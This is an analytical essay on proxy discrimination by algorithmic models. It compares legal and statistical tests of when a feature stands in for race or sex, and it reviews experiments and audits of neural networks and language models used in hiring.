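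Other researchers count a feature as a proxy only if the protected attribute is one of its causes. This definition is too narrow because it excludes some familiar ways of discriminating by proxy. For example, an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs could ask every applicant to collect shopping carts. Willingness to do so is a reasonable guide to those costs, but neither causes the other, since both depend on the person's health.

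None of these definitions distinguishes the case of poor territories from the case of poor buses. In both, postcode predicts ethnicity equally well, the model uses postcode in the same way, and people live where they do for the same reasons.

Definitions based on intention treat a feature as a proxy if somebody chose it to reach the group. That is the constitutional rule in *Feeney*, and the Supreme Court's reservation about pension status in *Hazen Paper* follows the same idea. If the company included postcode merely because it was on the form, postcode is not a proxy in either case. Hellman points out that on this view machine learning would involve almost no proxies.

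Tschantz concludes that no set of these parts is clearly necessary and sufficient, and that the label fits better as more of them are present. This is a sensible account of how people use the word, but a judge has to decide whether a particular feature counts.

### Why the feature is useful

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, propose a test for when a correlated feature stands in for a protected attribute. They define a neutral practice as proxy discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker "at least in part" because it does so. This can happen when the decision-maker wants to harm the group, or when the protected attribute helps predict something legitimate that the other data cannot capture more directly.

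They illustrate this with a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to BRCA testing, which detects genetic variants that greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Group members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers, which is presumably why membership predicts claims. If the insurer added applicants' genetic risk to the model, membership would probably no longer help predict claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. Although the higher price falls mostly on African Americans, membership is probably not a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that included race.

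The last row of the table shows the result of the same test for postcode. When the company adds ethnicity to the model, the weight on Southside disappears in the territories case but stays at −6 in the bus case, so postcode is a proxy only in the territories case.

In the mixed case, postcode loses only half of its weight when the company adds ethnicity. It is still a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's wording, because it is predictive "at least in part" through its link to ethnicity. Hellman describes their test as requiring that a feature be predictive *only* because of its link to the attribute, so postcode would not count as a proxy. She then objects that the test misses a bank whose model unintentionally excludes Black and Latino borrowers by zip code, because zip code also reflects wealth and income and would still predict repayment after the bank controlled for race. Her objection is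 much weaker against the "at least in part" wording. But that wording is hard to apply to a model with hundreds of features, because adding race will shift most of the weights slightly and a court would have to decide how large a part is enough.

Prince and Schwarcz also distinguish three reasons why a protected attribute might be predictive, which affect whether better data would help. First, the attribute may itself be the cause. A gene determines whether a person will develop Huntington's disease, so an insurer's model that cannot use the gene will rely on proxies for it, such as visits to a support group's website, and more data will only provide better proxies. Second, the attribute may stand in for something that is hard to measure. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, so a model may use proxies for sex until insurers can record how often each driver brakes suddenly.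 Third, the attribute may stand in for something the company could easily have measured but didn't. If a job requires height and the employer doesn't ask applicants for theirs, a model may infer sex from their Netflix viewing because men are taller on average.

The territories case is of this last kind. Ethnicity lowered ratings only because it determined who got which territory, and the company knows which territories it assigned. If the company included territory in training and then scored every applicant as though they would get an average one, postcode would have no weight.

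In real cases, a protected attribute often predicts an outcome for several reasons at once. Women live longer than men partly because of biology, partly because of social factors that nobody can measure well, and partly because of measurable habits such as smoking. If a life insurer's model infers sex from names, that inference may help it predict lifespan for all three reasons. Prince and Schwarcz call it "immensely difficult, if not impossible" to predict how likely a particular system is to discriminate by proxy.

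### What the label is for

Hellman thinks the definition of "proxy" cannot settle the matter, because people use the word in several legitimate senses. Besides the statistical and intentional senses, she discusses a historical one, in which a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains its correlation with the attribute. Zip code would often qualify, but membership of a support group for people with a genetic disease would not, since they might seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them.

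Hellman proposes asking when the law should treat a decision based on a correlated feature as if it were based on the protected attribute. The answer depends on the rule's purpose. In a club that allows proxy voting, a member normally chooses her own proxy. If the rules let the club's president choose who votes in her place, they may call that person her proxy, but the arrangement defeats the purpose of giving her a vote. Similarly, Hellman argues, deciding what should count as a proxy in discrimination law requires saying what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes and not others.

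She contrasts two views of the word "because". Suppose Jack sincerely rejects race as a criterion but unconsciously underrates Jamal, a Black applicant, and hires Jane, who is white. Jack has discriminated by race if discrimination depends on what caused his decision, but not if it depends on the reasons he would recognise as his own. Only the view based on causes allows for proxies that no human chose.

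Hellman takes that view. On the second point, she thinks the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them. A feature should therefore count as a proxy if the attribute is among the causes of the decision and using the feature expresses much the same thing as using the attribute. Her clearest example is a model that marks down graduates of Wellesley. People know Wellesley as a women's college, so excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. The feature behind Anna's deduction, captaining a women's chess club, looks like a proxy for the same reason.

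Hellman's test and the test of intention lead to opposite conclusions about a university that, to admit more Black and Latino students, prefers applicants whose parents did not go to college. Under the test of intention, the preference is a proxy for race because of the university's motive. Hellman thinks that this motive has no special significance and that preferring first-generation students does not express what preferring a race would, so she would not treat the policy as a racial preference.

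She thinks zip code is a less clear case than Wellesley, but that it may qualify in lending because people associate such exclusions with redlining, the practice of refusing to serve Black neighbourhoods. Rejecting job applicants from Southside would presumably express the same thing whether territories or buses explained the ratings, so her test gives the same answer in both cases. I find the test more convincing for Wellesley than for models in general. If a model rejects people based on a combination of twenty fields that happens to pick out women, the rejection expresses nothing to anybody, but those women are no better off than rejected Wellesley graduates.

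### Numerical limits

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes limiting a model's "proxy power", roughly the extent to which race indirectly explains its results. One suggested measure is how much the share of variation in outcomes that the model explains increases when an analyst adds race. If the share rises from 65% to 70%, the proxy power is 5%.

Fagan argues that when two models are equally accurate, a lender or employer should use the one with less proxy power. Where models are hard to compare, lawmakers could eventually set a cap, perhaps 5%, and ignore differences below it. Fagan also sees a limited case for banning features that substitute almost perfectly for a protected attribute when other features could do the same job.

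The cap distinguishes the two postcode cases. If nothing else affected ratings, postcode would explain 36% of the variation in the territories case, and adding ethnicity would explain the remaining 64%, far above the cap. In the bus case, postcode explains all of the variation, so adding ethnicity explains no more.

But the measure fails when postcode is a better stand-in for ethnicity. Suppose everyone in Southside belongs to the group and nobody in Northside does. In the territories case, postcode would then explain all the variation and ethnicity would add nothing, so a perfect stand-in would score zero. If half of the employees in each postcode belonged to the group, the score would be 100%, although postcode would reveal nothing about anyone's ethnicity. The measure records what the other features fail to capture about the group. Fagan warns that it can mislead, and the separate ban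 could catch the perfect stand-in, but for the many features in between, the cap would often favour the closer substitute.

Swisher proposes a ceiling on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two variables X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))],

summed over every combination of their values. If half of all employees belong to the group, guessing whether a given employee does is like guessing a coin toss, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. Once we know the postcode, the odds are 80 to 20 one way or the other, and the uncertainty falls to about 0.72 bits. Postcode therefore carries about 0.28 bits of information about group membership.

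Swisher would measure how much a model's decisions, rather than its inputs, reveal about race. If the sales company interviews everyone from Northside and nobody from Southside, and applicants live where past employees did, its decisions reveal the same amount as postcode does. Swisher's own example has the same figures, with a model recommending 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. If the ceiling were, say, 0.1 bits, these decisions would exceed it and the law would presume proxy discrimination. The company would then have to show that it had a compelling interest and that no less discriminatory design would serve that interest. Applicants would not have to identify the feature responsible, which is an advantage when a model has hundreds.

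However, the test does not account for why decisions differ between groups. It produces the same result for territories and buses, and would do so for a flawless measure of ability if the groups differed enough.

A ceiling of 0.1 bits is also lenient. The sales company's original model recommended 300 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. By the same formula, its decisions carry only about 0.024 bits of information about sex. Yet the model fails the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. A model that recommended 100 of 1,000 men and no women would still carry only about 0.05 bits, because little can be inferred about an applicant's sex from a rejection when nearly everyone is rejected. Swisher offers 0.1 as an illustration and expects agencies to adjust it with experience, but they would need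 different ceilings for selective and unselective decisions.

### Which tests are already law?

| Test | Poor territories | Poor buses | Position in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation alone | Proxy | Proxy | Evidence, but not enough for disparate treatment |
| Someone chose the feature to reach the group | Not a proxy | Not a proxy | Existing law of disparate treatment |
| Usefulness comes partly from the attribute (Prince and Schwarcz) | Proxy | Not a proxy | Disparate treatment if intended, otherwise a kind of disparate impact |
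| Expresses the same thing as using the attribute (Hellman) | Arguable | Arguable | Proposal |
| Cap on proxy power (Fagan) | Above the cap | Below the cap | Proposal |
| Ceiling on mutual information (Swisher) | Above the ceiling | Above the ceiling | Proposal |

Prince and Schwarcz's test comes closest to what people usually mean when they say that a model uses postcode *as* ethnicity. They classify unintentional proxy discrimination as a type of disparate impact, and do not claim that meeting the test proves disparate treatment. They want new laws because they think existing ones deal with this kind of discrimination badly. The applicants from Southside could prove that all of postcode's weight in the model comes from its correlation with ethnicity and still lose a disparate treatment case for lack of intent.

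Fagan's preference for the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models largely follows existing disparate impact law, while the cap would be new. Fagan also makes an argument about disparate treatment that a court could accept without new legislation. If a university knows that high school predicts some applicants' race almost perfectly, and other information would serve its purpose equally well, continuing to use high school suggests that it wants to select by race. The argument would apply even if only 100 of 40,000 applicants had attended segregated schools. Fagan cites the Supreme Court's remark in *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993) that a "tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews".

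This could help Anna, since few applicants list a women's club but all who do are women. She would need to show that the company knew about the deduction and could have predicted sales equally well without it. The Court in *Bray* was discussing activities that are an *irrational* object of disfavour, and a company whose deduction helps predict sales will argue that its reason is rational.

### Neither direct nor indirect?

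The philosophers Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2025 that some algorithmic cases are neither direct nor indirect discrimination, the European counterparts of disparate treatment and disparate impact. Such a case could arise in a variation on Anna's case where the model deducts five points for women's clubs but also rewards a language qualification that more women than men have, so that it recommends men and women at the same rate.

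In an earlier book, which Hellman quotes, Lippert-Rasmussen defined discrimination as treating someone worse than others because she has, or is believed to have, some feature that they lack. If "because" refers to a decision-maker's reasons, nobody treated Anna worse because of her sex, since nobody at the company chose the deduction or thought about her. That seems to rule out direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination normally requires a disadvantage to the group, and women as a group do as well as men. Yet Anna lost an interview through a deduction that only women incur and that exists only because managers gave women poor territories.

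She may still be able to challenge the deduction on its own. Tschantz notes that although the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brings disparate impact cases only when the overall results are unequal, private plaintiffs can challenge a single part of a selection process. But if only 20 of 1,000 female applicants list a women's club, a court may find the effect on women too small to count as disparate impact.

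The better reply is to reject the assumption that discrimination depends on reasons. If it depends on causes, the case is direct discrimination even though nobody intended it, because Anna's sex helped cause the deduction. Courts already have a precedent for this idea. Weerts and colleagues cite *Dekker* (1990), in which the European Court of Justice treated a decision based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination because pregnancy and sex are inextricably linked. The reply also fits Anna's complaint, which is about how the company treated her, not how women fared on average. It still needs a limit on which causes count, or a postcode that reflects decades of segregation would qualify as easily as a women's club.

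According to Prince and Schwarcz, US state insurance laws often prohibit insurers from using certain attributes but generally do not recognise disparate impact claims. If an insurer's model uses a stand-in for one of those attributes without anyone intending it, a customer may have no claim for either disparate treatment or disparate impact.

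## How can one show that a model treats people by an inferred attribute?

Anna's case is easy to investigate because the sales company's model has a separate weight for women's clubs, which an expert can read directly. A neural network combines thousands of intermediate numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning. To show that such a network treats people by an inferred sex or race, an investigator has to show by experiment that the network infers the attribute and that its decisions would change if the inferred sex or race were different.

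### Photographs of celebrities

Lohaus and colleagues tried to show both for networks trained to satisfy demographic parity. They used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling", "young", "male" and "attractive". Each network learned to predict one label from a photograph, while a penalty in training pushed it to say yes equally often to two groups, such as men and women. The penalty was

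λ × (average score of one group − average score of the other)²,

where a larger λ makes unequal scores more costly. At prediction time the network received only the photograph.

The last layer of their main network, ResNet50, turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers, and the decision is a weighted sum of these. The researchers kept these numbers fixed and trained a simple classifier to predict each person's group from them. They repeated this for 12 values of λ and 72 pairs of labels, using one label in each pair as the prediction target and the other as the protected attribute.

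The results suggest that the networks met the constraint by keeping the groups apart and holding them to different standards, rather than by discarding whatever distinguishes them. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger constraint tended to make the group easier to recover, and in 62 of them the trend was statistically significant. When the target was "attractive" and the protected attribute was sex, the accuracy of the guesses rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%. Most of the pairs involved traits that no discrimination law protects, such as wearing glasses or having a fringe, so the count is evidence about the training method, not a tally of potential legal violations.

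As with the chest X-rays, this does not prove that the networks used the attribute. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, point out that a network that encodes only features relevant to its task can still reveal group membership if those features differ between groups. That could explain why even the unconstrained face network revealed sex with roughly 90% accuracy, but not why that accuracy rose when only the demand for parity grew and the photographs and target stayed the same.

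Parikh and colleagues also prove that a network satisfies demographic parity if its internal numbers have the same distribution in both groups. On a version of the Adult census data, they used a method designed to remove group information, and the gap in positive decisions shrank from 40 percentage points to 4. Their measure of how well the group could be recovered fell from 0.93 to 0.58, where 0.5 is about chance. The model therefore came close to parity with little information about the group, but its AUC on its actual task fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Ordinary training also rewards accuracy, which may be why the face networks learned to infer the group instead. Divol and Gaucher's theorem, that the best blind predictor under parity relies on an estimate of the group, is another reason to expect this. Lohaus and colleagues did not test methods that remove group information, and do not expect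 their findings to hold for them.

### An imitation with two thresholds

To find out whether the decisions depended on inferred sex, Lohaus and colleagues built a second kind of network that uses inferred sex openly. It has two outputs, or "heads", on top of the same last layer. One head, f(x), scores the target label, and the other, g(x), predicts the protected attribute, with values that training pushes towards 0 or 1. The decision is yes if

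F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

is positive. Suppose g is 1 when the network takes someone for a woman and 0 when it takes them for a man, and that a₁ = 0.6 and a₂ = −0.2. A man then needs an f above 0.2, while a woman needs only an f above −0.4. Anybody between those values gets a yes if the network takes them for a woman and a no if it takes them for a man.

Both heads are weighted sums of the same last-layer numbers, so they can be merged into one without changing any decision. For example, with two such numbers, if f = 3z₁ + z₂ and g = 2z₂, the merged rule is 3z₁ + 2.2z₂ − 0.2. Someone who inspected only the merged network would see the same architecture as in the constrained networks, and no sex classifier.

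The researchers then used the two heads to imitate each constrained network, searching for the values of a₁ and a₂ that made F agree with its decisions as often as possible. When the target was "attractive", the imitation disagreed with the constrained network about as often as another constrained network trained from a different random start did. They could also approximately recover the decisions of an unconstrained network by subtracting a multiple of g from the constrained network's score. The imitation was less faithful on some other tasks, such as predicting who was young.

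Finally, they tested how decisions would change if the network had inferred the other sex for each person. They kept f(x), replaced g(x) with the median value for the other sex and recalculated the decision. This swap changed up to 30% of decisions for the most strongly constrained networks, whereas retraining a network with a new random seed changed only about 7%. The swap changed up to 35% for networks trained on "massaged" data, in which the developer flips borderline labels before training to equalise the groups. It turned rejections into acceptances only for one sex and acceptances into rejections only for the other, as one would expect if each sex had a separate threshold.

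When the target was "smiling", the constraint narrowed the gap between men and women only from 15 to 10 percentage points, and the swap changed few decisions. Lohaus and colleagues concede that in such cases it is hard to tell whether disparate treatment is occurring.

*Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) describes a related privacy attack, which infers the group a person belongs to by comparing the predictions of an ordinary model with those of a version adjusted for fairness. If the adjustment works roughly like adding a multiple of g, the differences between the predictions should reveal the group. The attack requires only the predictions, which an attacker, or in principle an applicant's lawyer, could collect from an online service before and after its owner adjusts the model.

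Chris Russell, one of Lohaus's co-authors, later helped turn the two-headed network into a general toolkit, *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024). It extends the technique from demographic parity to many other fairness measures, such as equal error rates. When someone's group is not available at prediction time, a second classifier estimates it, and the toolkit applies a different threshold to each inferred group. *OxonFair* makes the technique easier to use but does not test the legal claim that Lohaus and colleagues based on it.

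### From two thresholds to a legal claim

Lohaus and colleagues argue in three steps that the constrained networks commit disparate treatment. First, a decision based on inferred sex or race can be disparate treatment, just like one based on declared sex or race. Second, the two-headed network commits disparate treatment because it changes people's scores according to their inferred group. Third, the constrained networks behave in the same way, and the relevant legal tests are based on systematic behaviour.

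The first step is sound, but the case they cite does not support it. They say the plaintiffs in *Hunt v. Cromartie* demonstrated that location had served as a proxy for race, but the U.S. Supreme Court made no such finding. *Abercrombie* and the grandfather clause cases would have been better authority. Their other argument does not depend on precedent. A doorman who turns away Black customers discriminates even though he relies on appearance and never asks anyone's race, and the networks likewise work from photographs. However, the doorman knows what he is doing, and it remains open whether a company must know what its network is doing for this to count as disparate treatment.

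The second step is strong where an employer uses such a network as a hiring test. Title VII bans separate cutoff scores on hiring tests, and a developer who puts a₁g(x) into the formula has deliberately made the score depend on inferred sex. Lohaus and colleagues also rely on *Troupe*, in which the court accepted better treatment of other "similarly situated" employees as evidence of discrimination. They consider two people similarly situated if they have similar scores on f, the head that predicts the target without any fairness constraint.

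That depends on what f measures. Suppose f predicts sales from records of salespeople whose managers gave women the poorer territories. A woman with the same predicted sales as a man is then probably the better salesperson, and the extra points for women may only correct the prediction. Lohaus and colleagues accept this defence when the training data do not measure performance directly and are known to be biased, though they expect it to succeed only in very narrow circumstances. The defence would fit their main experiment rather well, since it is hard to see how a label for attractiveness could establish that two people deserve equal treatment.

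They also admit that finding some suitable f proves nothing by itself. Any score r can be rewritten as

r = (r − a₁g) + a₁g,

which makes it look like a neutral score plus an adjustment for sex. The decomposition is informative only if there is an independent reason to treat the first part as the proper standard of comparison.

The third step is the weakest, because the researchers made the swap in the imitation and not in the constrained network. The two agree on most real photographs, but the swap combines one person's f with the other sex's g, and these may not occur together in any photograph. Suppose the constrained network had learned to lower the scores of people wearing makeup. On real photographs, that would produce many of the same decisions as lowering the scores of women. But the network would also lower the score of a man wearing the same makeup, and the imitation would not.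 A penalty for makeup might still be a proxy for sex, but the applicant would have to prove it in a different way.

The swap was also bound to change some of the imitation's decisions, since the formula contains g. The informative finding is how much weight the formula had to give g to reproduce the constrained network's behaviour.

Legally, the comparisons in *Troupe* are evidence of an employer's reason, not a definition of disparate treatment. A company could accept all the experimental results and still deny that it acted because of sex.

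Lohaus and colleagues say the method also cannot show that sex changed the decision for any particular person, because retraining alone changes some decisions. They can estimate that people whose f falls between the two thresholds were probably affected. This estimate would be more useful in a case about an employer's general practice than in a claim by one applicant.

They limit their conclusion to some fairness methods on some datasets. It is most convincing where an unconstrained model would treat the groups very unequally and the developer enforces parity strictly. In their plots of an unconstrained network's last layer, men and women were mixed, and the two groups separated only under the constraint, so the experiments do not show that a hiring model commits disparate treatment merely because it leaves out sex. They place themselves between Kroll and colleagues, who thought that building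 fairness into training was safest, and Bent, who thought that race-conscious training could itself be disparate treatment.

### Changing a name or a college

If a model takes sex as an input, there is a much simpler test. d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019), in *Conscientious Classification*, recommend running a set of applications twice, once with everybody in the protected group and once with nobody in it, and comparing the decisions. With A for the decision, s for membership of the group and x for everything else, the test measures

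E[A | s = 1, x] − E[A | s = 0, x].

If a model has no sex field, changing only an applicant's recorded sex never changes the output, even if the model gives lower scores to applicants who list women's clubs. The tester has to change a clue to the attribute instead, usually a name. Language models are convenient to test this way because they can take whole résumés as input. A model that receives a name but no separate field for race or sex still satisfies treatment parity.

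An, Huang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, published in 2025 as *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*. It covered about 361,000 résumés, according to *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026). The researchers report in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* that the models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, favoured women and disadvantaged Black men when qualifications were identical. The effects were small, at 1–2% according to a later summary.

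Other experiments have produced conflicting results on race. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect the cause is post-training, the later stage in which developers try, among other things, to correct biases. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, report that models preferred White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black men fared especially badly.

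These results are hard to compare. In the Wilson and Caliskan study, models converted résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers and ranked the résumés by similarity, rather than giving each one a grade or a yes or no. The 85.1% also measures how often the models favored White-associated names, not how strongly. But different designs may not fully explain the disagreement, because even audits of a single model have produced conflicting results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites one study that found extensive racial and gender bias in one version of ChatGPT, and another that found neither in that version.

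A name can also affect a model for reasons unrelated to race or sex. *Fragile preferences* reports that Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although the researchers had selected names that avoided racial and ethnic cues. The order of the résumés generally mattered even more. An experimenter who compared a single Black-associated name with a single White-associated one could easily mistake such a preference for racial bias. A reliable test therefore needs to use many names and vary the order of the résumés.

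In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) show how much the result can depend on the rest of the prompt. They gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest different races and sexes, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With little other context, the four open models showed racial gaps of less than about two percentage points.

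The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B selected Black candidates for interviews at a rate 11 points higher than White candidates with the same résumés. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

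Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap in the Meta test, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. The researchers examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision had flipped with the demographic cue, and none of it acknowledged the cue. A company therefore cannot clear such a model of discrimination by reading its explanations.

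In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They compared Howard with Georgetown and Morehouse with Emory. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black, while Georgetown and Emory have mostly White students. The colleges in each pair are in the same city and have broadly comparable academic standing. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges, although they were given neither a name nor a race. This is close to Anna's situation, except that the inference helped the group it identified.

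All these tests show that a *cue* affected a decision. The college test alone cannot show that the models responded to race, because they might have favored Howard over Georgetown for another reason. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge this and looked inside the models for further evidence.

### Editing the representation of race

A language model represents each piece of text it reads as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates layer by layer. Karvonen and Marks collected activations from an existing set of invented decision scenarios in which names or explicit descriptions signalled race and sex. They averaged the activations for each racial group, then rescaled the difference between the averages to get a direction u in activation space that corresponded to race. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

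They then changed the activations while the model was reading actual résumés. If v is an activation, its component along u is v·u. The edited activation is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is halfway between the two groups' averages. If White-associated texts average 4 along the race direction and Black-associated texts average 2, every text gets a 3. The rest of the activation stays as it was. The researchers did this for both race and sex, at every layer and for every piece of text.

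The racial gaps usually fell below one percentage point and always below 2.5. The models otherwise worked almost as before. On a general knowledge test, three of the four lost about one point or less, and the smallest, Gemma-3 12B, lost 3.7.

The edit also reduced the gap in the college test. The researchers had derived the race direction from scenarios unrelated to the four colleges, so if the models had favoured Howard only for its computer science courses, removing that direction should have had little effect. The result suggests that the college affected the decision partly through the same internal feature as a racially associated name. Of the evidence discussed here, this comes closest to showing that a model had something like Heather Cooke's suspicion about Samantha Elauf's headscarf.

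Karvonen and Marks also avoid two weaknesses of earlier experiments. Lohaus and colleagues made their swap in an imitation of the model they were studying, and the chest X-ray researchers trained a new classifier. Karvonen and Marks edited the original model, so their edit is better evidence about whether the model *used* the information.

But a direction that separates Black-associated from White-associated texts may also encode class, region or any other difference between the texts, and the edit would remove that too. Directions also do not always transfer to new settings. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 experiment by Nguyen and Tan that roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. Their own study covered only Black and White candidates and two sexes, and they could edit only open models because the method requires access to a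 model's internal calculations.

### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

The swap, the name tests and the edit all change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is the wrong way to detect racial discrimination because it treats race like a drug in a clinical trial, which could be given to one of two otherwise identical people to measure its effect. On Kohler-Hausmann's account, social meanings and practices make race what it is, so race cannot vary while everything connected with it stays the same. This objection is conceptual, unlike the familiar practical objection that no experimenter can change a driver's race in the middle of a police stop.

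Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and evaluates it, as "cruel" does. Identifying discrimination therefore requires an account of what the racial category consists of and a moral theory of how it is fair to treat people given what the category is, as well as a finding that race made a difference.

US courts often describe the question in the way she rejects. According to Phenomenal World (2019), the computer scientist Judea Pearl supports his causal theory of discrimination with a passage from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the court asks what the employer would have done if the employee had been of another race "and everything else had been the same". In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court similarly tells courts to change one thing at a time. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann, in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*,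 call the but-for test inherently ambiguous. Anna's dispute with the company over the right male comparator is an example of this ambiguity.

The standard reply is that experiments do not need to change anybody's race, only what the decision-maker perceives, which an experimenter can do by changing the name on a résumé. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, describe this as the predominant view among researchers on causal inference, who commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question this view by asking what people perceive when they perceive race. If perceiving someone as Black includes making assumptions about that person's school or neighbourhood, changing the name changes those assumptions too.

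This matters less in law than in philosophy. An employer who assumes that a Black applicant went to a worse school, and rejects him for it, is relying on a generalisation about his race, which *Manhart* does not allow. The same reasoning should apply when a model attaches an assumption to a name because of the race the name suggests. The company could better argue that the name suggested something else, such as age or social class, and that a different Black-associated name would have had no effect, which can be tested with more names.

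Another response is to use path-specific methods, which map the routes by which race affects a decision and require someone to decide which routes are objectionable. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) presents these methods as an alternative to switching race on and off, but calls the underlying social science problem "ridiculously hard". In Anna's case, someone would have to decide whether it is objectionable for sex to affect the score through club membership, and whether it is objectionable for sex to affect it through years of experience. Those decisions raise again the moral question that Kohler-Hausmann says no experiment can answer.

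*Counterfactual Causation* defends the counterfactual model across several areas of law, including employment discrimination, against a different objection, which concerns outcomes with two causes that are each sufficient alone. This problem arises when a model would have rejected an applicant for her sex alone and also for her lack of experience alone.

Kohler-Hausmann's objection is a bigger problem for the experiment on faces than for the name tests. An experimenter can change a name and leave the rest of the application unchanged. Lohaus and colleagues changed g(x) and kept f(x) fixed, as if f(x) had nothing to do with sex. But both heads take the same photograph as input, and f(x) may already reflect ideas about what an attractive woman or man looks like.

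### What each method could prove in court

| Method | What it can prove | The company's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the attribute from the model's internal state | The model had the information | It did not use it |
| Swapping the attribute in an imitation (Lohaus and colleagues) | A parity-constrained network behaves as if it had separate thresholds | The imitation works differently, and people with equal f are not similarly situated |
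| Changing a name or other cue | The cue changed this decision, or changes decisions on average | The cue stands for something other than race or sex |
| Editing the internal representation (Karvonen and Marks) | The decision depended on a feature the model also uses for race or sex | The edit removed other information too |

An applicant who wants to prove but-for causation would do best to change a cue in her own application. Anna's lawyer can delete the word "women's", run the form again and see the score rise from 57 to 62. If a model's answers vary from run to run, the lawyer can submit each version many times and compare how often the model recommends her. The court would still have to accept that deleting the word counts as changing her sex, but the deletion's effect on the score would not be in doubt.

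Averages are less useful to an individual. If a model interviews 50% of White candidates and 52% of equally qualified Black candidates, most rejected White candidates would have been rejected even if they had been Black. The average could support a claim about the employer's regular practice if the gap is reliable and the test resembles the way the employer uses the model. The second condition matters because Karvonen and Marks found that a model that passed with a short prompt failed once the prompt described a real company. For the same reason, a clean audit may not show an employer how the model treats candidates in actual use.

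Internal evidence would be most valuable when the company offers an innocent explanation for a cue. If it says that its model scores Howard graduates higher because of their courses, an expert can remove the direction that represents race inside the model and check whether the higher scores remain. The same test on a face network trained for parity would answer the complaint that Lohaus and colleagues tested only an imitation. A judge would need to hear how the expert found the direction, what else it represents and whether removing it damaged the model in other ways.

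None of these methods shows why a manager chose the model or whether anyone at the company knew what it did. To prove a facial classification, the plaintiff must persuade the court that a feature inside the model is a term of the company's rule. For other claims of disparate treatment, she can offer the experiments as circumstantial evidence of someone's reasons.

A rejected applicant also needs access to the model. Kim and Eisler, who also think that algorithms are easier to test than people, argue that the real obstacle is a lack of information. Their argument is about disparate impact, but it applies here too. The applicant usually doesn't know which model scored her, what prompt the employer used or how anyone else fared. She might be able to repeat a name test on a commercial language model, but without the employer's prompt she would be testing a different system. To edit the model's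 representation of race, she would need the model itself.

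## Whose intent counts when a model makes the decision?

Suppose the sales company bought its software from a vendor. An expert can show that the finished model takes five points off for women's clubs, but not that anyone intended it to. The vendor's engineers never saw the company's records, the company's staff never saw the weights, and the manager who turned Anna down saw only a score of 57. Unless a rule refers to sex on its face, a disparate treatment claim normally requires showing that someone had a discriminatory reason.

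### Software has no purposes

Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, point out that disparate treatment is a concept made for human discriminators. It depends mainly on discriminatory intent, which an algorithm cannot have by itself. They therefore think it "highly contestable" to equate disparate treatment with the use of a protected attribute in a model, and they doubt that the concept applies to the non-human parts of a system. On this view, a model's list of inputs cannot establish disparate treatment, but it also cannot rule out disparate treatment, because the people who built or used the model may have had discriminatory intent.

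Banks and colleagues go further and call the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" for AI systems, because complex models are so opaque that a court can infer little from them about what their developers wanted. They also expect courts to follow *Hernandez* and hold that a model doesn't classify by race when it recreates racial categories from other data, so they see no route to a constitutional claim.

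Software has no purposes of its own, but a company can still be sued for discrimination over decisions its software makes. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used an online application form that asked for a date of birth, and its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. One applicant discovered this when she resubmitted her application with a later date of birth and the company offered her an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued for age discrimination, and in 2023 the company settled for $365,000.

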